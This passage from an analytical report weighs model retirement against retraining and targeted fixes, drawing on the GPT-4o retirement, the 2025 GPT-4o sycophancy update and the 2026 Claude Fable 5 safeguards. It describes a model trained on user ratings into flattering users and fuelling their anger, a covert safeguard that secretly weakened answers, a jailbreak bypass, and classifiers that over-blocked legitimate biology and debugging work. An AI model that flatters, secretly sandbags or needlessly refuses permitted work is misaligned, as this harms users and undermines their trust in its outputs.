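The protesters most often asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46 percent of the posts that made a demand) or to restore or keep access to GPT-4o (42 percent). But keeping an old version available also keeps its known faults in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI had rolled back the worst case, the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it still counted a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

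Users thus valued the model for traits close to those its developer wanted to repair. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Many protesters rejected such explanations. About 13 percent of the posts that made a demand objected to portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded, or to similar dismissals. Users can be attached to a model and still have a sound complaint about losing it at short notice.

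A provider could try to keep the old model and correct its faults from outside. OpenAI did something like this in September 2025, when it began sending sensitive and emotional messages to other models. The change most affected people who used GPT-4o for emotional support. Protesters objected to this too. In Wu's study, 21 percent of the posts that made a demand opposed routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions in the model's behaviour.

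Another remedy is to retire the old weights but let people choose the style they miss. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a base tone such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. This changes the model only for people who ask for it, so it has the main advantage of a targeted intervention. It may not be enough for everyone, since in 28 percent of the posts that included a reason, users argued that no equivalent replacement existed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were trying to build their own versions of the model shortly before its retirement.

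OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API after removing it from ChatGPT, but the dated snapshots there did not include the version ChatGPT had used since March 2025. Developers could use that version only through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026. As of Wu's study, published in August, the most recent snapshot was from November 2024, so someone who moved to the API to keep GPT-4o got an earlier model than the one they remembered.

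OpenAI gives institutions more help with the transition than it gives individuals. According to its page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, these customers can switch on selected older models for a limited time while they finish projects or adapt their workflows. Temporary access gives people time to move their work and limits how long the old models' faults remain in use. It helps less with users' attachment to a model, because the model is still withdrawn at the end.

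### Developers whose software stops working

When a provider retires a model, every API request to it fails. Software that calls the model stops working until a developer replaces the model's name and, if necessary, rewrites the prompts.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured when developers switch away from retired models. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and compared the date of each change with the model's shutdown date. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82 percent of the migrations came after the shutdown. Half of all migrations came more than 39 days after the shutdown.

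Two coders read a sample of late migrations and found that 40 percent repaired a live application, 14 percent only tidied up a list of models, and about 45 percent looked like planned changes and mentioned no failure. The study missed developers who did not name the old model when they described the change. It also covered only public code, and large companies with private code may plan better.

In about 8 percent of the genuine migrations in the sample, the failure was hard to notice because the software had caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or an invented answer. One program for recognising dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

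Switching to a new model usually took little work. Programs that only sent prompts to the model needed a median of six new lines of code. Those that let the model use tools needed 63, and those that searched documents for it needed 155. Programs built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the developer's own training no longer fitted the replacement. In 94 percent of the migrations, developers had to edit the source code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file, where they could have changed it in one line.

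Counting lines of code leaves out the work of checking whether the new model behaves as well as the old one. Only 4.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report one such check in *Prompt Migration*. Their company, Tursio, sells a search program that turns questions into database queries and calls language models about 33 times per question. Tursio had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed all its tests. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98 percent and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3 percent.

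GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than the old model and guessed less. For instance, it no longer sorted results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time", because the prompt had never told it to. It passed every test after Tripathi and colleagues wrote longer prompts with explicit rules and examples. Even a good replacement can create such work for a customer. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was weaker, because the team had tuned the old prompts to the old model, and any other model was likely to do worse at first.

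Companies have to do that work repeatedly. Tursio had a year's notice before GPT-4-32k was shut down. It moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then withdrew with only three months' notice. A company case study, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), reports forced migrations about every 12 months, each affecting every product built on the retired model.

### How much notice helps

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, while OpenAI usually gives at least six months. Anthropic also publishes dates before which it will not retire its active models, and it has committed to preserving the weights of retired ones. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for its main Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. ChatGPT users got about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement.

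Kim finds that late migrations are less common when the notice period is longer. In the study's statistical model, doubling the notice period lowers the odds of a late migration by about 60 percent, though individual cases follow this pattern less consistently. The figures below do not include the correction for false matches.

| What the provider retired | Days of notice | Migrations after the shutdown |
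|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Six months' notice did not reliably help. The clearest success was the retirement of the Assistants API, which came with a year's notice, but the API was a whole interface, not just a model. Developers had to rewrite their programs to leave it, which may have made them start earlier. A year's notice may well be better than two months', but one case is weak evidence for how much better.

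Kim argues that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice, since only 8 percent of the migrations that named a new model were to a different company's model. But longer notice also keeps a model's known faults in service longer. For an ordinary retirement, better warnings might help as much as more time. Kim suggests that providers send a warning with each API response, because an email about the retirement may go to a contractor who has left. Developers could also automatically check their software for models that are about to shut down.

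### How much of this concerns retraining

Most of these reactions had causes other than retraining. Developers had to migrate because providers withdrew models, and Replika's users lost a feature. None of these studies followed a chatbot's users through a small retraining update and measured whether they lost time, money or trust.

The protests over GPT-4o mixed several complaints. OpenAI had replaced one model with another and also removed the menu that let subscribers choose between models. In Lai's analysis, 52 percent of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed also mentioned users' rights, consent or choice, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about being forced. The first group had only 31 posts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Expressions of grief were no more common in that group than in the others. Some of the anger was therefore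 probably about being forced to switch, and OpenAI could have reduced it by keeping the menu, however good or bad the new model was.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) reports that OpenAI had updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice under the same name by November 2023, without making the change visible to developers who used that name. Their prompts could stop working even though they had changed nothing. Developers can avoid this problem by using a fixed snapshot of the model.

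*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured such changes with three dated versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, checking whether answers met requirements that the prompt either stated or left out. Most updates left the results about the same or improved them, but in 22.9 percent of cases the newer version did worse. Losses of more than 20 percent were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48 percent less likely than its May version to give them.

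These results fit the experience at Tursio. People come to depend on model behaviors they never asked for, and the developer has no list of those behaviors to test against. A business can protect itself by writing its requirements into the prompt, but someone who only chats with the model may not know what they relied on until it changes.

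## Two incidents in detail: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's users noticed that the model had begun to flatter them. OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then restored the old weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and altered its safeguards several times in two months, but apparently never changed the weights. Both companies published dated accounts of what they did, so the repairs can be compared.

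### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health or make them too dependent on the model.

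The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably contributed to the sycophancy. Memory made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

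A simple example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the balance 0.2 points toward flattery. The honest answer's lead is then

with one change: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1

with both changes: 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1

An engineer who tested each change alone would see the honest answer score higher both times. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes the model more and more likely to give it. OpenAI has not published the real weights of its signals or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

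### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model was likely to pass because the update had trained it to get good ratings of this kind.

None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and favourable ratings and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

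This fault was common in ordinary conversations, so even a modest test could have found it if someone had thought to look. The incident is therefore a better argument for broader testing than for avoiding retraining. It is also a reason not to combine many changes in one update, because these changes could not have reinforced one another in a small retraining run with a single purpose.

### First the prompt, then the rollback

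OpenAI monitored use of the new version and feedback on it over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI changed the prompt about three days after the rollout began, and it spent most of that time finding out there was a problem. A faster way to patch the model would have saved hours at most, but a test for sycophancy could have prevented the incident.

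OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the harm, but it published no measurements. The prompt left the tendency to flatter in the weights and also affected people who had seen no flattery. It was a stopgap while the company prepared the rollback. The rollback removed the fault, but also the improvements OpenAI had intended. Rolling back was a fairly easy choice because the new version was only days old. After three months, many people would have adapted to it, and going back would have disturbed them again.

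OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI published lower health scores for the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, which suggests that it has kept at least part of this last promise.

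### Fable 5's classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend important software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own applications, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

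Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and dangerous ones score at least 70. If it blocks everything that scores 70 or higher, an attacker can get an answer by disguising a dangerous request so that its score drops from 85 to 65. If it blocks everything that scores 40 or higher, the disguise fails, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable's margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic blocked most requests about biology and chemistry.

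At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, but rates differed widely between users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to Opus 4.8 one day but soon afterwards no longer did. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects outside testers' experiences. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

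The Vals AI results also show how much the choice of fallback model matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked, and 55.6 percent when the testers counted each refusal as a failure. So more than a third of the test consisted of blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. For exam questions, a good fallback made a very high false positive rate almost harmless. But software developers who had not turned on fallback received only a refusal when a request was blocked.

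The classifiers also had a downside for people whose requests they never flagged. Anthropic began keeping all customer traffic with the model for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to leave its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt of its chat application, and planned to address the problem through training in future models. Companies that build their own products on the API do not get that prompt, so the fix may not have reached their users.

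### The safeguard users could not see

Anthropic had added one more safeguard, which it disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage before Anthropic rewrote it. The safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as work on training systems or specialised chip design. Anthropic would deliberately make Fable's answers to these requests worse, without telling the user. The three possible methods it named were changing the prompt, adding a steering vector, and light fine-tuning of the kind that produces LoRA adapters. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

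This was close to the design that Stickland and colleagues recommend. But their steering vector pushes the model to refuse, which users can see, while Anthropic's version produced weaker answers that looked normal.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Many researchers were furious, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the same research.

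Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It said that flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, which apologised and explained the original choice. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower, and the company had expected to release it quickly with very few false positives. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

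### Whether users should be told

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is partly convincing. A visible block gives an attacker a clear result after every attempt, which automated attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues can exploit. If the model gives a plausible but weaker answer, the attacker has to work out whether the safeguard acted. The developer can then narrow the safeguard so that it blocks fewer innocent people.

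But an innocent person who unknowingly gets a weakened answer cannot correct for it. Someone who knows that Opus 4.8 answered can reword the question or use another tool, while an engineer who receives deliberately poor advice about a training system may spend days following it. The engineer also cannot report the false positive, so the developer loses one of the best ways to find out that its classifier is wrong. This makes the claim that hidden safeguards produce very few false positives unusually hard to check.

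The doubt also extended beyond the 0.03 percent of requests, because anyone working on machine learning who got a bad answer from Fable could wonder whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had intervened. Lambert told readers that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Researchers testing models would have had the same problem, because their scores could have included weakened answers without their knowledge.

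Anthropic had disclosed the policy in general terms, but this could not help users judge a particular answer. They need a notice when the intervention happens. The notice doesn't have to reveal exactly what triggered the classifier, and Anthropic's API gives only a broad category. The notice must also be visible in the software people use. When Fable ran inside Claude Code, a switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had produced the answer.

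Anthropic showed users when it intervened in biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do the most damage, and made its classifiers there robust enough to withstand probing. If visible safeguards are acceptable in those areas, it is hard to see why a safeguard against competitors had to be secret. The same reasoning applies to any steering vector that makes an answer worse, since users normally cannot tell that a model is being steered.

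### The suspension and the new classifier

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline two days after the reversal. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass some of its safeguards, and the US government learned of the report. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

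| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make the hidden safeguard visible |
| 12 June | The US government issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
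| 7 August | Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier |

Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that such a standard would halt almost all new releases. It later reported that several less capable models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got from Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the comparison matters if it is accurate, because a bypass adds little danger if it unlocks only what other models already offer.

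Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic also agreed to political conditions for the model's return, which were to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

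The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of that technique, and the classifier that Peng and colleagues tested did less well on altered versions. Anthropic does not claim that the model is impossible to jailbreak, and it expects people to find more jailbreaks of varying severity.

### What the new classifier cost programmers

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it acknowledged that the system now flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging and sent them to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares results on Mercor's own benchmarks from before and after the suspension.

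| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: finding faults from records of a running system | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services tasks for agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all the decline was in debugging. This makes sense because a programmer looking for the cause of a crash does much the same work as someone looking for a weakness to exploit. On the two kinds of software task together, the July version scored 54.8 percent, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8, the model that replaced Fable, scored 45.3 percent, so the classifier removed roughly half of Fable's lead. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed.

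Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier but does not report how many tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, so other changes to the service may have contributed. Still, the 19-point drop on debugging is larger than most losses in the retraining experiments, which shows that a change outside the weights can disrupt existing work as badly as retraining. A company that built a debugging tool on Fable in June would have found it much less reliable in July, although the model's name was the same.

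### Whether the weights changed

Some users thought that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted coding work. Anthropic explained that some routine coding tasks would fall back to Opus 4.8. In its account of the July return, Anthropic mentions a new classifier but no new weights. Retraining Fable under the same name would also have broken the company's promise to keep snapshots fixed.

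Mercor's steady result on professional services tasks fits this account, since new weights would probably have affected those tasks too. The result isn't proof, because a stable average can hide many negative flips. Fable 5's weights probably stayed the same, although only Anthropic can verify this. The first days may be a small exception. If Anthropic used light fine-tuning for its hidden safeguard, some flagged requests ran on slightly altered weights while the rest ran on the originals.

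### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic knew at launch that its biology classifier was too broad, but believed the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a better classifier. It kept working on the classifier after the release and announced a replacement on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

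Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules on what to block, to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data and checked that the new version still generally blocked dangerous requests.

People could now ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help them learn biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the substitute, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed compared with the old one, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85 percent came from more accurate classification and how much from a smaller safety margin.

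Security work also became easier, at least with the next model, Fable 5.1. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested it on programming tasks a day after its release on 1 September and noted in *Agents on Rails* that it "does security work now". Because Fable 5.1 was a new model, their test cannot show whether Anthropic had loosened the classifiers or changed something else.

### Comparing the repairs

These two cases cannot show whether retraining or patching goes wrong more often. They are well known because something went badly wrong, while updates and patches that cause no trouble rarely get a detailed public account. The companies also chose which figures to publish, and each was defending its own conduct. The two companies could not simply have swapped remedies either. A classifier would have done little to stop flattery, and OpenAI had a good earlier version to restore. Fable 5 was new, and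 the reported fault was in its safeguards, so the closest option to a rollback was leaving customers with Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First response | A new system prompt, about three days after the rollout began | Access disabled for everyone on the day of the government's order |
| Main repair | A rollback that took about 24 hours | A new classifier, with the model back after 19 days |
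| People affected | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | All customers during the suspension, then mainly those with flagged requests |
| How to reverse the change | Release a corrected update later | Loosen or retrain the classifier |
| What users could see | No advance announcement, only a change in the answers | A notice at each fallback, after the hidden safeguard ended |

The new classifier was the slowest of these repairs. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, but that period included negotiations with the government, and Anthropic does not say how long it took to train and test the classifier. Anthropic took about a day to decide to make the hidden safeguard visible, and the change reached users over the following days. A targeted fix is therefore fast mainly when its parts already exist, as the substitute model did here.

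Both companies could reverse their technical changes, but not all the consequences. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it could not undo any decisions people had made on the advice of the version it withdrew. After Anthropic restored access to Fable, its subscribers had still lost most of a trial period. The company had planned to include the model in subscriptions at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June, but subscribers had it for less than four days of that period. When Fable returned, Anthropic again included it for a limited time, at first for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

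The two incidents also affected different people. The GPT-4o update put all the model's users at some risk, and probably did the most harm to people who relied on it for personal advice, a use OpenAI admits it had not prioritized. Fable's classifiers left most users unaffected and mainly hindered biologists, security researchers and programmers, whose legitimate work resembles misuse. In August 2026 a consultant could use Fable with almost no interference from the classifiers, while a scientist designing molecules for a new drug was still getting answers from Opus 5 instead.

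## What retraining and targeted fixes cost in money and time

Retraining can mean a half-hour fine-tuning run or months of work on a new model, so the price ranges from a few dollars to hundreds of millions. AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing budgets, and no major developer appears to publish the price of a single post-training update. Outsiders have to estimate that price from stock market filings, the reported size of training runs and the hourly price of renting processors.

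### Training

Developers rarely repeat pre-training to fix a fault, so the largest published figures are a poor guide to the cost of repairs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models, including their post-training. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. At two Chinese companies, final runs took about 23 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent and about 12 percent of the $216 million Z.ai spent, though the MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain.

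Denain and Wu, who wrote the analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, convert the size of a training run into money like this:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a processor can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The assumed price is $1.50 to $3 per hour.

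The same method gives a rough price for post-training. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an open Nvidia model with 253 billion parameters. Its reasoning training took about 10²³ operations, or 140,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $210,000 to $420,000 at $1.50 to $3 per hour. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than a thousandth as many operations. The two operation counts may not cover the same work, because developers disagree about what counts as reasoning training.

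Small repairs cost almost nothing to run. The AI agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used to repair small models needed about 30 minutes on one processor per attempt, which would cost at most $1.50. Finding out which training works can cost much more. At all three companies in Denain and Wu's analysis, that kind of work cost several times as much as the final runs. If a final post-training run costs $300,000 and makes up a tenth of the computing bill, the total is $3 million. The one-tenth share comes from entire research programmes, so this estimate may be too high for a small fix.

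For the largest models, $3 million may be far too low. GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, and GPT-5 relied more on post-training. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

### Testing the new version

Testing agents is expensive because the model takes many steps on each task and rereads a growing record of its work at every step. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports the cost of running three frontier models on several sets of programming problems. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost several hundred dollars, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Developers may need dozens of passes while they work on a new version. Thirty passes through SWE-bench Multimodal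 alone would cost $66,000 at $2,200 each.

Prices vary widely between tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, reports an average of $13 per evaluation on its cheapest benchmark. It leaves out a web-browsing test of Claude Opus 4.1 because the expected cost was about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for 242 runs from that project at about $46,000, or $190 per run. The price also depends on the software around the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent setups. A developer testing its own model probably pays less, since it doesn't have to buy access at the public price.

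Such tests can measure average performance, but nobody could afford enough of them to rule out rare failures. The leaderboard project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or $1.84 per attempt. At that price, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion attempts without a failure and cost $5.5 billion, more than OpenAI is estimated to have spent on research computing in 2024. Simple chat questions cost much less each, but a developer would still need three billion of them.

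Red-teaming can cost more than the training it checks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, five times as many as Nvidia used for Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reasoning training. At the same hourly prices, the search would have cost between $1.05 million and $2.1 million. Human attackers can be cheaper. The contest that tested 22 models in spring 2025 paid $171,800 in prizes, less than $8,000 per model, not counting the organisers' and judges' time.

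### Rollout, old versions and customers

A rollout takes engineers' time but little extra computing, because the new version answers requests that the old one would have answered. Keeping the old version available costs more because it needs its own processors, which may sit idle much of the time as customers switch to the new one.

Suppose a provider keeps ten copies of an old model in different data centres, and each copy needs eight processors. At $1.50 to $3 per processor per hour, the 80 processors cost about $88,000 to $175,000 a month. If the provider promises customers six months' notice, keeping the old version running adds roughly $0.5 million to $1 million to the cost of the update. A targeted fix avoids this expense because the provider runs only one set of weights.

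Customers also have to test the new version. A full run of *CFAgentBench* (2026), for example, makes five attempts at each of 40 construction finance tasks. At public prices, the computing costs about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8, and less than $3 with the open models tested.

Staff time probably costs customers much more than computing. If 10,000 businesses each spend $50 on computing and four hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, they spend $4.5 million in total. That would exceed the $3 million the provider spent on the repair in the earlier example, but none of it would appear in the provider's accounts. Kim's study of migrations found that the code changes are usually small, so most of this time would go on checking the model's answers. Customers may need to run the same checks after a provider changes a classifier.

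### The running cost of a targeted fix

A provider pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference, the computing that produces each answer, with every request. Epoch AI draws this distinction for language models, and it also applies to safety classifiers. A classifier has to read harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so its cost rises as people use the service more.

The computing overhead depends on the design. It was 23.7 percent for the version of Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic tried on live traffic, and its successor needs far less. Applying a steering vector takes almost no extra computing. If a service already runs a classifier, training it to recognise one more attack may not raise the monthly computing bill.

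People also have to watch for new attacks, review complaints and adjust the threshold. A team of six, at $400,000 a year each, would cost $200,000 a month. One team can maintain many fixes, so only part of that cost should be counted toward any single fix.

False positives can easily become the largest cost. The monthly loss is

F = N × f × c

The total loss from false positives is F = N × f × c, where N is the number of harmless requests, f is the share that the classifier wrongly flags, and c is the average loss per wrongly flagged request. Suppose a service receives 500 million harmless requests a month, and each false positive wastes $2 of somebody's time. If the classifier flags 0.05 percent of them, F is $500,000 a month. If it flags 1 percent, F is $10 million.

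A good fallback model reduces c, and the provider may even save money if that model is cheaper to run. Users then bear most of the loss, so a provider that counts only its own spending will underestimate the total loss.

### When the two cost the same

Suppose retraining costs R once and completely removes the fault. A targeted fix adds a share o to the monthly serving cost S, and false positives cost F each month. The two options have cost the same after

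T = R / (oS + F) months

If R is $3 million, S is $10 million, o is 5 percent and F is zero, the targeted fix costs $500,000 a month and the break-even point is six months. The fix is cheaper than retraining if the provider expects to need it for less time than that. These numbers are assumptions, and the break-even point changes a great deal with o and F.

| Overhead (o) | Monthly loss from false positives (F) | Break-even point |
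|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | 6 months |
| 5% | $0.5 million | 3 months |
| 5% | $10 million | About 9 days |
| 23.7% | $0 | About 5½ weeks |
| 0.5% | $0 | 5 years |
| 0.5% | $0.5 million | About 5½ months |

A more efficient classifier helps much less if it still blocks many harmless requests. Cutting the overhead from 5 to 0.5 percent extends the break-even point from six months to five years if the classifier blocks no harmless requests, but only from three months to about five and a half months if such blocks cause losses of $0.5 million a month.

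The sooner a model will be replaced, the stronger the financial case for a targeted fix. If the provider will replace the model after four months, the targeted fix in the original example costs $2 million, compared with $3 million for retraining. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or one about every two and a half months. A provider that updates this often can apply a targeted fix for about $1.2 million and then include the repair in the next planned update, which should cost much less than retraining separately.

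The formula leaves out several costs. If the classifier costs $1 million to build, the break-even point falls from six months to four. If instead customers spend $4.5 million testing the retrained model, it rises to 15 months. The formula also omits the harm from attacks that get past either repair, which may matter more than all the other terms when the fault is dangerous.

Whether a classifier or a repair to the weights is cheaper can depend mainly on the size of the service. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. If research computing cost about $9 billion, serving probably cost a similar amount, or $750 million a month. A classifier that added 5 percent would cost $37.5 million a month. A repair that replaced it would pay for itself in less than three days if it cost $3 million, and in less than three months if it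 cost $100 million. A classifier for one model would cost less, because OpenAI serves many models, but a very popular service still has a strong reason to make its classifiers efficient or move repairs into the weights. For a company that spends $100,000 a month on serving, the classifier would add $5,000 a month, and a $3 million repair would take 50 years to pay off.

### The European code of practice

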